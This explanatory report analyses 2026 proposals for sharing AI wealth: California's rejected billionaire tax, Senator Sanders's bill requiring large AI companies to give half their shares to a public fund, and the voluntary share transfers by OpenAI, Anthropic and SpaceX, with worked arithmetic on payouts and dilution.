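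The dispute over the net gain is mostly about how long people would stay away. Boll and colleagues argue that a permanent response to a one-time tax makes no sense, because leaving after 1 January 2026 would not save anyone from this tax, and if no second one followed, people would return or new billionaires would replace them. David Gamage, one of the tax's drafters, called the Hoover study a "bad faith analysis", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Will California’s Billionaire Tax Pay Off?*, and said that recent taxes on high incomes in Massachusetts and on capital gains in Washington had raised more than predicted.

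This reply depends on people believing that the tax would never return. Boll and colleagues accept that passing the measure would probably have made further wealth taxes more likely, in California and elsewhere. Their paper also estimates that a permanent tax on billionaires of 1% a year would raise a lot of money, and a billionaire who read it could reasonably decide to leave.

The forecasters also disagreed about how much income tax billionaires pay. CalTax's *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion* reports an estimate by the tax analyst Jared Walczak that the state could lose over $3.5 billion a year. Boll and colleagues reply that Walczak assumed the richest people earn taxable income in proportion to their wealth. Company filings show that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, owed no California income tax on their shares in its parent company, Alphabet, in 2019,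 2020 or 2023, because they sold none and received no dividends.

According to Fortune (2026), even if every billionaire had left California, the lost income tax would have taken 25 years to reach $100 billion.

### Who left in time

By April 2026 Forbes had listed seven billionaires who had left California or might leave. Two of them, Page and Brin, held almost a quarter of the state's billionaire wealth. Boll and colleagues think that Page might have left in time to avoid the tax, because he has spent most of his time in Florida since late December 2025. Brin reportedly divided his time between Nevada and California and still worked at Alphabet's California offices, so he probably remained a resident. Mark Zuckerberg bought property in Florida but continued to run Meta from California.

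Three others on the list, Peter Thiel, Don Hankey and Travis Kalanick, might also have left before the deadline. If they and Page all left in time, the forecast would fall from $104 billion to $89 billion, mostly because of Page.

These moves are weak evidence of how many people would have avoided the tax. Buying a house elsewhere does not end California residence, which depends on where a person's family, work and business ties are. Some departures had other causes. Larry Ellison, whom early forecasts counted as a Californian, had declared Florida his home in 2023. Since the measure failed, no tax office or court will rule on the disputed cases.

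The moves show how much the revenue depended on a few people. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, also expected a court challenge to the measure's residence date. If judges had found the date unlawful, they would have had to replace it with the earliest lawful one. If that date had fallen after the vote, everyone who moved away during the 2026 campaign would have escaped the tax.

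### The campaign and the vote

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the measure from early on and tried to keep it off the ballot. In June the union offered to cut the rate to 2%, but his office still considered the tax fundamentally flawed. Planned Parenthood and the main teachers' union, usually allies of the Democrats, also opposed it, arguing that one-time money would not solve the state's budget problems. Others warned that wealthy taxpayers would leave. Senator Bernie Sanders held rallies in support.

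Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times what supporters spent (Hwang 2026, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*). Brin alone gave more than $100 million. The drafters estimated that he owned about $120 billion of Alphabet shares. The tax on those shares would have been $6 billion, so his donation was less than 2% of that amount. Only a few hundred people would have paid the tax, and each had good reason to spend heavily to stop it. The benefits would have been spread over millions of patients, many of whom might not have noticed them.

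When the Associated Press called the result on 9 November, 52.8% of the votes counted were against the tax and 47.2% were in favour. Most voters under 30 supported it, while about seven in ten of those aged 65 and over opposed it, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Among people with household incomes below $100,000, the group most likely to use Medi-Cal, only about half were in favour. Unlike West Germany's expellees in 1952, they could not expect a payment of their own.

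Spending on this scale probably affected such a close result, but nobody can say by how much. Voters had also heard reasons to doubt the measure from politicians they normally trusted. The polls that favour public ownership of AI companies were taken before any opposing campaign like this one.

On the same ballot, Californians voted to make permanent a higher income tax rate on individuals earning more than $371,000 to fund education. That tax already existed, so voters knew what it did, and it took much less from any one person than a tax on a whole fortune would have.

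Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, a measure backed by billionaires that bans new state taxes on people's financial assets. The legislature cannot override it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Supporters of the tax are therefore worse off than before. The union plans another attempt in 2028 if the legislature does not find money for health care, but it would also have to persuade voters to lift the ban.

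## The Senate bill to take half the shares of large AI companies, 2026

The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make large AI companies give the US government half of their shares. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced it as S. 4825 on 18 June 2026. The government would hold the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, use their votes to influence the companies, and pay out up to 5% of the fund's value each year. Unlike California's measure, which would have taxed only billionaires, the bill would also apply to shares that ordinary savers own.

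The idea comes from *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They argue for it partly as restitution, because companies trained AI models on people's work without asking. They point out that most of this material came from ordinary people's posts and videos, so nobody could work out what each person had contributed. Compensating the whole public avoids the search for proof that defeated many Black farmers. But the bill would also tax makers of chips and robots, who may not have copied anyone's work.

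### Which companies would pay

A company would owe the tax, whether or not it made a profit, once it took in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies the tax would reach, and treats this breadth as a practical problem. Yet if Growiec and colleagues are right that the gains will go to the owners of chips and machines, a narrower fund could miss most of those gains.

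A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business. After the split, the AI company could not own shares in a non-AI business, lend to one, share a director with one or form a joint venture with one. Axios doubts that large technology companies could say where their AI business ends. The deadline is also short, since the Bell System took almost two years to break up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

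Paying in shares avoids the valuation problem that complicated California's tax, since half the shares are half the company whatever it is worth. But the split would create a similar problem, because owners would have a strong incentive to leave patents, cash and profitable contracts in the untaxed business.

An anti-inversion rule would stop companies from escaping the bill by moving their legal home abroad. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, US law would still treat the combined company as American if the American company's shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it did significant business there. The rule exempts companies with substantial operations in their new home country, and it would do little about AI companies founded abroad.

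### One new share for every old one

A company can't give the government half of itself by issuing half as many shares as it already has. If it has 100 shares and issues 50 more, the government owns 50 out of 150, or a third. For the government to own a fraction *f* of a company with *N* existing shares:

new shares = N × f ÷ (1 − f)

For new shares to make up half the total, a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. Someone who owned 10 of the original shares would still have 10, but out of 200, so their stake would fall from 10% to 5%.

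The bill uses only newly issued shares, so the Treasury doesn't have to collect shares from millions of people. Congress could get the same result by making existing shareholders hand over half their shares. The bill overrides any limit in a company's own rules on how many shares it may issue. If a company underpaid, the target would rise from 50% to 60%, which would require 150 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

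The government would receive the same mix of share classes that each company already had, so a founder who controlled 60% of the votes through special shares would drop to 30%.

### A one-time tax that returns

Sanders's summary of the bill calls the tax "one-time", but each company would owe the tax when it crossed the $200 million threshold and again whenever it issued more shares, including shares for its staff.

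Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and the fund owns half of it. The company then sells $20 billion of new shares to build data centres. It is now worth $220 billion, and the fund must still own half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The fund | $100 billion | $110 billion |
| New investors | none | $20 billion |
| Original private owners | $100 billion | $90 billion |

The original owners lose $10 billion if the company raises $20 billion by selling new shares. The company would probably borrow the money instead, which would leave it with more debt if AI fell short of expectations. This part of the tax would fall on new investment, unlike a levy on existing wealth.

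The threshold would also discourage growth. If a start-up with sales of $190 million and a value of $3.8 billion grew past $200 million in sales, its owners would keep half of a company worth about $4 billion. They would be better off staying small unless they expected the company to more than double in value. Many founders do expect that, so the threshold would mainly hold back companies with moderate prospects. The bill adds together the sales of companies under common control, so a company couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting up. But it doesn't obviously stop founders from selling out for cash just before they reach the threshold, and the most likely buyers would be the largest AI companies.

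Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that any forecast about investment is speculative, and that AI is probably lucrative enough to withstand the tax. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites a projection that AI investment in the United States will reach nearly $600 billion this year, but those investors expect to keep what they build. The Hoover Institution adds that the value of AI depends on companies continuing to invent, whereas oil paid for Norway's fund. Investors might also fear a second levy on their remaining shares, as they could have feared in California.

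A smaller yearly tax would spread out the cost. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in 2021 that large companies contribute shares worth 2.5% of their value each year. At that rate, the public would own half after about 27 years.

### The $1,000 cheque

Sanders's summary estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. With a population of about 342 million, the sum is right:

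5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 342 million = about $1,020 each

This assumes that all the money goes on cheques. The bill also allows Congress to spend it on health care, education, housing and the environment, and the fund would first deduct its running costs.

| Value of the fund | 5% payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| $14 trillion | $700 billion | $2,050 |
| $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
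| $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 |

If share prices halved, the cheque would eventually halve too, but the bill softens a crash slightly by basing the cheque on the fund's average value over the year. If prices halved midway through a year, that year's cheque would be about $770 and the next year's about $510. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, argues that companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, and the bill forbids it to use the fund to rescue failing companies, but families who had come to rely on the cheques would also lose income.

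The fund would hold only shares in AI companies. These should do well if AI replaces many workers, so the fund would be good insurance against losing a job to AI. But the Congressional Research Service notes that earlier technology booms often ended in crashes, and that slow returns on AI investment could make a recession more likely. If that happened, the cheques would shrink just as people were losing work for other reasons.

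It's also unclear where the cash would come from. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders expects it to come from company dividends, but he conceded that many AI companies aren't profitable. The fund would own half of each company, so to receive $350 billion it would need the companies to pay $700 billion in dividends, which is more than the projected AI investment in the whole country this year. If they paid dividends of 1% of their value, the fund could send each person about $200.

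Selling shares would fill the gap for a while. The bill provides that no payout shall require a sale, which Axios and Roll Call both read as a ban on sales. Bearer-Friend and Polcz support the bill in their 2026 blog post *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, but they suggest regular sales, which they think would not weaken the fund's influence. If the fund sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest borrowing against the shares, which carries the risk that Mongolia ran with its mining revenue.

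### The Alaskan model

The bill cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as a precedent. That fund has over $89 billion, or roughly $120,000 for each Alaskan, while Sanders's fund would have about $20,500 for each American. Yet Alaska's 2025 dividend was also $1,000, because the legislature spends most of the fund's payout on public services. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022.

Congress would have the same choice, because the bill only authorises the 5% payout. Lawmakers would have to vote for the money each year and decide how much of it to spend on cheques. That leaves the fund as exposed to yearly politics as a universal basic income would be.

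Each year, the fund would pay the people then alive, so unlike the Alaska Native settlement, it would not exclude children born after a cut-off date. Nobody could sell their claim to a speculator.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Sanders's fund would instead take shares from existing owners, including workers with pension savings. An individual's share of the fund would be worth $20,500, so people with less than about $41,000 of taxed shares would come out ahead on paper. Technology companies with significant AI business make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If the tax covered all of these companies' business, someone with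 about $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index would break even. The break-even point would probably be higher, since the tax would not cover their non-AI business.

### Seven commissioners and half the votes

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's approval, from seven lists, four written by the Senate majority leader and three by the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to one party, but a party that controlled both chambers would choose every candidate. The president could dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

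With exactly half the votes, the commission could block most shareholder decisions but not win a vote if every other shareholder opposed it. In practice many small shareholders don't vote, so the commission would usually win. It would also put as many representatives on each company's board as its votes allowed. These representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

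The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, expects companies to compete for political favour instead of customers. It also points to the Clayton Act, which bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies. Under the bill, people with the same employer and the same goals would sit on the boards of all the main competitors. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate them, but that ban would be hard to enforce.

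These worries also arose over Social Security in the 1930s. According to the Hoover Institution, the original 1935 law provided for a large reserve, and politicians debated investing it in company shares. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported Social Security, feared that this would give the federal government too much economic power. Congress restricted the reserve to government bonds, and within four years had largely given up building it.

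Canada's state pension fund shows that a government can limit political interference. An independent process selects the fund's directors, who appoint the managers and set the investment policy. The federal government needs broad agreement from the provinces to change the rules. Sanders's commission would have weaker protection, because a later Congress could rewrite its goals or spend its fund by passing an ordinary law.

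### Disagreements on the left

Some critics who share Sanders's aims have the opposite worry, that a government with a stake in AI companies would become too friendly to them. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public ownership would encourage the government to remove regulations and suppress competition. The cheques would strengthen this incentive. AI companies would surely point out that a safety rule cutting their value by 10% would cost a family of four about $400 a year.

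Avi-Yonah (2026), a tax scholar, adds in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that voters might blame the government for harm done by companies it partly owned. He calls the proposal a good beginning but would rather the government held a "golden share" in each leading company, which would let it veto major decisions, as its share in U.S. Steel does. Golden shares would give the public control but not much money. He doubts that Sanders's fund would produce lasting revenue anyway, since AI companies rarely pay dividends.

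Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that owners get information directly from a company and can act before harm occurs, whereas regulators usually react to it. They criticise fellow progressives for assuming that companies must pay taxes in cash, although technology billionaires hold their wealth in shares. They also reject voluntary deals between AI companies and President Trump as a form of corruption.

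Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who has worked with Sanders on AI bills, has proposed a cash tax on AI companies' revenue or on tokens, the units of text their models process (Osmonbekov 2026). The rate would rise automatically with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs in construction and care. The tax would raise cash when workers needed it, without requiring a share sale. But later governments could repeal it, which is the risk that early ownership is supposed to avoid.

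### Excise, direct tax or taking

The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law in court. The outcome would depend largely on whether the tax is an excise or a "direct" tax. Congress has wide power to impose excises, which are taxes on activities or transactions. But the Constitution requires it to divide any direct tax among the states by population, so a state with a tenth of the people must pay a tenth of the tax. Congress could not divide a tax on AI companies this way, because many states have hardly any AI companies.

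The bill calls the tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity". Challengers would argue that the amount owed depends on how many shares exist, not on how much AI business a company does, so the tax looks like a tax on property. The later charges on new shares would be easier to defend, because issuing a share is a transaction and the federal government taxed share issues until the 1960s. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the meaning of a direct tax is far from settled.

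Shareholders could also argue that the government was taking their property, for which the Constitution requires fair payment. Courts don't normally treat taxes as takings, but this one would transfer half the control of particular companies, and a judge might think that went beyond raising revenue. If the government had to pay the market price, it would owe $7 trillion, the full value of the shares, and the public would gain nothing.

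Bearer-Friend and Polcz defend taxes paid in kind by citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case supports collecting a tax in something other than cash, but it doesn't settle the questions about direct taxes and voting control, because the Constitution's rule on direct taxes binds Congress and not the states, and the shells gave Maryland no vote in anyone's business. The West German ruling that the post-war levy was not an expropriation is not a closer precedent, because that levy left owners in control.

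### What the poll asked

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that 69% of Americans supported making AI companies transfer half their shares to the public. The figure comes from the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) by Verasight, a polling company. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, just as Sanders published his bill, and weighted the answers to match the population.

Verasight told half the sample that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The other half saw the same question with Sanders's name.

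| | Senator not named (849 people) | Sanders named (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Support was 69% among respondents who saw the version without Sanders's name and 64% among those who saw his name. The margin of error was 2.8 points for the whole sample, which implies about four points for each half, so the difference could be chance. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans backed the version without his name. Among Republicans who saw his name, support was 48%.

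Most supporters chose "somewhat", and the question had no "don't know" option. A third of people chose "don't know" when the same survey asked whether AI companies' own policy proposals served the public or the companies themselves. The question about the bill also left out the forced break-ups, the government directors and the effect on pension savings, which opponents would mention constantly in a campaign. California's billionaire tax faced such a campaign although only a few hundred people would have paid it. This bill would affect everyone who owns shares in the companies.

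### Prospects after the elections

The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no later action. Roll Call thought the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

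The bill still faces several obstacles. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders will have to introduce it again. President Trump could veto it. He has said he likes the idea of the public becoming a partner in AI companies, but he has pursued voluntary agreements. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Congress can pass taxes by a simple majority under its budget procedure, but rules on breaking up companies and choosing their directors probably wouldn't qualify. A version passed this way might keep the tax on shares but lose most of the public control that Sanders wants.

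## Voluntary share transfers by AI companies, 2026

While Senator Sanders's bill to take half the shares of large AI companies was in committee, three AI companies or their leaders offered shares voluntarily or discussed doing so. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, discussed giving the US government a stake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put 5% of its shares into a fund for public purposes. Elon Musk promised every American child one share in SpaceX, his rocket and AI company. The Windfall Clause proposed that companies promise part of their future profits, whereas these offers would transfer ownership before most of the profits exist.

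| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5% of the company, according to press reports | 5%, plus up to 2% each time the share price rises by half | One share per child |
| Who decides how to use it | The government, probably with Congress | Anthropic's board, then four named managers | Musk, within the rules for children's accounts |
| Who receives | Citizens | Not settled | Children who have an account |
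| May they sell? | Citizens would get payments, not shares | The fund may sell or donate its shares | Not before the year they turn 18 |
| Can the giver back out? | Yes, until a contract or law binds it | Later additions are optional, and Anthropic owns the fund that holds the first 5% | Yes, until the shares arrive |

### OpenAI's talks with the White House

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a national wealth fund, paid for partly by AI companies, that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, calls the fund the paper's most radical idea. The paper also called for lower taxes on wages and higher taxes on corporate income and capital gains, but it did not specify a corporate tax rate.

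In June, President Trump told reporters in the Oval Office that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and promised that "the public will become very rich" (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). He also confirmed that he had discussed ways of making the public a partner in the companies, though nobody had yet named a figure.

The Trump administration had already acquired stakes in other industries. In 2025 the Commerce Department replaced a grant to the chipmaker Intel with a demand for 10% of the company. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, report that this stake is now worth five times what the government paid, and that deals with more than two dozen companies have followed. They support public stakes but complain that these deals have involved little or no public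 debate. The Intel case also shows that "voluntary" can be a loose description, because a company that needs a grant or a permit may not feel free to refuse.

On 2 July it emerged that OpenAI had proposed giving the Trump administration a 5% stake and was in early talks, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted each of the leading AI companies to contribute 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1–5% and describes more than a year of discussions with White House officials. The best-supported figure is 5%, but it was an opening proposal, not an agreed gift.

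If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $146 for each American. Wider participation would matter far more than OpenAI's gift. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% rather than the 50% he wants, the same payout rule would give each person about $100 a year instead of about $1,020.

But the wider version may be no easier to pass than a tax. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*, reports the Financial Times' view that any formal step would probably need Congress's approval. And a company that declined to match OpenAI's gift would keep its shares and still benefit from any goodwill the others' gifts earned for the industry.

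### What Anthropic transferred

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, a month before it listed on the Nasdaq. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline".

Stockholders have almost certainly approved the fund. The final prospectus, filed on 19 November, records that Anthropic had already transferred 846,840,960 shares, according to the Japanese news report *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The report doesn't describe a vote, but the October terms required one before the transfer.

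At the listing price of $83, the shares were worth about $70.3 billion. Divided equally among all Americans, that would be a one-time sum of about $205 each. The 5% is based on the company's shares as of 30 June, counting convertible debt as shares. Anthropic then sold more than a billion new shares in and alongside the listing, which reduced the fund's stake to roughly 4.5%.

### Five steps or eighteen

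The October wording could be read in two ways. Each 50% rise could be measured from the previous milestone, so that the steps compound, or from the original baseline, so that every step is the same size. The gap between the two readings is small at first but becomes very large.

| Addition | Share price if steps compound | Share price if each step is half the baseline | Fund's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
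| 1st | $124.50 | $124.50 | 7% |
| 2nd | $186.75 | $166.00 | 9% |
| 3rd | $280.13 | $207.50 | 11% |
| 5th | $630.28 | $290.50 | 15% |
| 6th | $945.42 | $332.00 | 17% |
| 18th | far above $830 | $830.00 | 41% |

Suppose the price rises tenfold, to $830. If the steps compound, the price has passed five milestones but not the sixth:

1.5⁵ = 7.6 and 1.5⁶ = 11.4

stake = 5% + (5 × 2%) = 15%

If each step is half the baseline, the price has passed eighteen:

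(10 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 18

stake = 5% + (18 × 2%) = 41%

The final prospectus supports the compounding version. According to 日本時事新聞, the first milestone is 50% above $83, and each later one is 50% above the one before it. Someone who read only the October announcement could reasonably have expected a 41% stake at ten times the listing price. At that price, the company would be worth at least $14 trillion, and the gap between the two stakes more than $3.6 trillion. The other version would also have become unworkable eventually, since adding 2% for every rise of half the baseline would give the fund the whole company after a 25-fold rise.

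The fund's stake could reach 15% at most. The board has approved the scheme but will decide each time whether to add shares, and it may add less than 2%. If it adds nothing, the stake stays at 5% or less. If Anthropic issues new shares for each addition, each issue slightly dilutes the fund's existing stake, so five additions of 2% would bring a 5% stake to about 14%.

The prospectus also changed the measure from company value to share price, so Anthropic can't reach a milestone just by raising money and growing larger. The closing price must have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and the average over the last ten days must be above it too. These conditions stop a brief spike from triggering a gift, but a three-month boom wouldn't trigger one either, even if many people lost their jobs during it.

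### A fund that the giver owns

The fund is a limited liability company that belongs entirely to Anthropic. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to non-profits and direct payments to particular groups. One example it gives is help for workers harmed by AI. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

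Anthropic has moved its shares to a company it controls. If it had given them to an independent American charity, the law would have committed them to charitable purposes and Anthropic couldn't have taken them back. Its other shareholders give up nothing economically until the fund sells shares or gives them away, because until then Anthropic still owns them indirectly. An owner can normally rewrite a subsidiary's rules, so how firmly the shares are committed will depend on governance rules that the board has yet to approve.

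Until then, the board decides what the fund pays out; after that, four managers will decide. Chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark are co-founders of the company. The fourth manager, Neil Buddy Shah, chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. He also runs a health charity, which gives him some outside experience.

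The general public has no formal role in governing Anthropic. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but the founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote. The trustees choose their own successors. The fund's shares have no votes, but according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shares of this class generally become ordinary voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. So if the fund gave its shares to citizens instead of selling them, the citizens could vote, though the founders could still outvote them.

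The fund has no lock-up and can donate its shares or sell them, publicly or privately, to pay for its work. It can therefore help people before Anthropic pays any dividends, whereas Sanders's fund would have trouble finding cash. Selling early, however, would give up the later gains that make an early share worth having.

Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Only a quarter of that will go to the new fund. The rest comes from the co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their holdings and from a scheme that matches employees' donations. The prospectus describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable. The matching scheme is already under way and cost the company $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating expenses. But employees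 choose the charities they support, and nothing requires the money to reach people who have lost work because of AI.

### One SpaceX share for each child

Musk's promise differs from the other two because children would own something themselves. They would receive it through Trump Accounts, investment accounts created by the tax law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have one, and the government puts in $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028.

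To open the account, a parent or guardian has to apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, online or on a form, and then confirm their own identity to activate it. The application includes the child's name, date of birth and Social Security number, which officials can compare with government records. The number makes it difficult to invent a child or enrol the same one twice. Nearly all babies born in American hospitals receive a number soon after birth, so most families already have one.

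With Trump Accounts, the government maintains the list of account holders, so a donor needs only to choose a group. Without that list, a donor who wanted to give something to every child would have to find about 73 million people and check who they were. Alaska's enrolment officers spent years building a roll of 80,000 people, and officials processing discrimination claims from Black farmers spent years judging who qualified. The 2025 law lets charities give equal amounts to broad groups of account holders, such as all children, everyone born in certain years or everyone in a certain area. In December 2025 the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife Susan used this route to pledge $250 to each of 25 million children, or $6.25 billion in total.

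The list includes only enrolled children. Parents who don't file tax returns, distrust the government or never hear about the accounts may not sign up, and their children are probably among the poorest. Children without Social Security numbers can't join. Using the list solves the problem of fraud, but the list doesn't measure need and can't identify adults whose work AI has replaced.

Withdrawals are allowed from 1 January of the year in which the child turns 18, so a child born in June 2020 would get access in January 2038. From then on, most of the rules for retirement accounts apply. Withdrawals are generally taxable, and people under 59½ usually pay a 10% penalty unless they use the money for certain purposes, such as higher education or a first home. If AI disrupts employment within a few years, most families could not withdraw the money when they needed it.

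The accounts also don't suit a gift of shares in one company. Under the 2025 law, the money must stay in low-cost funds that track a broad index of mainly American companies until the year the child can first withdraw it. Unless the government relaxed that rule, someone would have to sell any donated SpaceX shares and put the proceeds into these funds. The children would then have a safer investment, but they would get very little of any exceptional gain from SpaceX.

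The value of "one share" is also not fixed. If every child had an account, the gift would cost $7.3 billion for each $100 of the share price. If SpaceX split each share into ten before Musk delivered them, each child would receive a tenth of the value unless he gave more shares. A split would not change Anthropic's 5%. American courts don't normally enforce a bare promise to make a gift, so children could not expect to sue Musk successfully if he changed his mind.

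### Speed and consent

A voluntary transfer can happen quickly. Anthropic announced its fund in October and had moved the shares by mid-November, whereas Sanders's bill has not left committee. Owners who agree to give also have no reason to campaign against the transfer, as opponents did against California's one-time tax. Nor do they have reason to move abroad to avoid it or to claim in court that the government took their property.

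Shareholder consent is easiest to obtain before a company lists, when there are relatively few shareholders to persuade. People who bought Anthropic shares in November could read about the fund in the prospectus and decide whether $83 was still a fair price. An ordinary listed company that gave away 5% of its shares without warning might face lawsuits from investors who had expected it to pursue profit. Anthropic's directors have more freedom to give shares away because it is a public benefit corporation, which means they must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

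OpenAI's offer has few of these advantages. It would need a government willing to accept the shares, cooperation from competitors, and probably a law to create the fund. SpaceX's offer would move faster because Congress has already created the accounts.

### What the givers gain

Critics doubt the companies' motives. Lichtenberg reports that the policy analyst Anton Leicht called OpenAI's April paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". The Financial Times reported that OpenAI hoped its gift would maintain good relations with the administration and limit political damage. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, describes Anthropic's pledge as coming amid growing public hostility to AI in the weeks before a record-breaking listing. A company about to sell shares benefits financially from a good reputation, but this doesn't reduce the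 value of the shares it donates.

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, points to the conflict of interest that critics also saw in Sanders's fund. Zuckerman warns that a public fund might shield AI companies from regulation and competition while they struggle to become profitable. A voluntary donor can also choose the timing and terms that suit it, and a government hoping for further gifts has another reason to be lenient.

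Some invented numbers show when a gift works as insurance. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its owners see a 20% chance that Congress will take half their shares:

expected loss without a gift = 20% × $500 billion = $100 billion

They then give away 5%, worth $50 billion, and this lowers the chance of the law to 5%:

expected loss with the gift = $50 billion + (5% × $475 billion) = about $74 billion

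The gift leaves the owners $26 billion better off and the public worse off by the same amount. The owners gain as long as the gift cuts the chance of the law passing to below about 10.5%.

If the law had only a 2% chance of passing to begin with, the public could expect just $10 billion from it, and a gift of $50 billion would be far better. People who think Congress will never pass a large transfer should therefore welcome these offers, but anyone who thinks Congress might pass one has reason to worry that the gifts could make it less likely. None of the three offers would legally prevent Congress from taxing the companies later, so the danger to the public is that voters and politicians will decide the companies have already paid their share.
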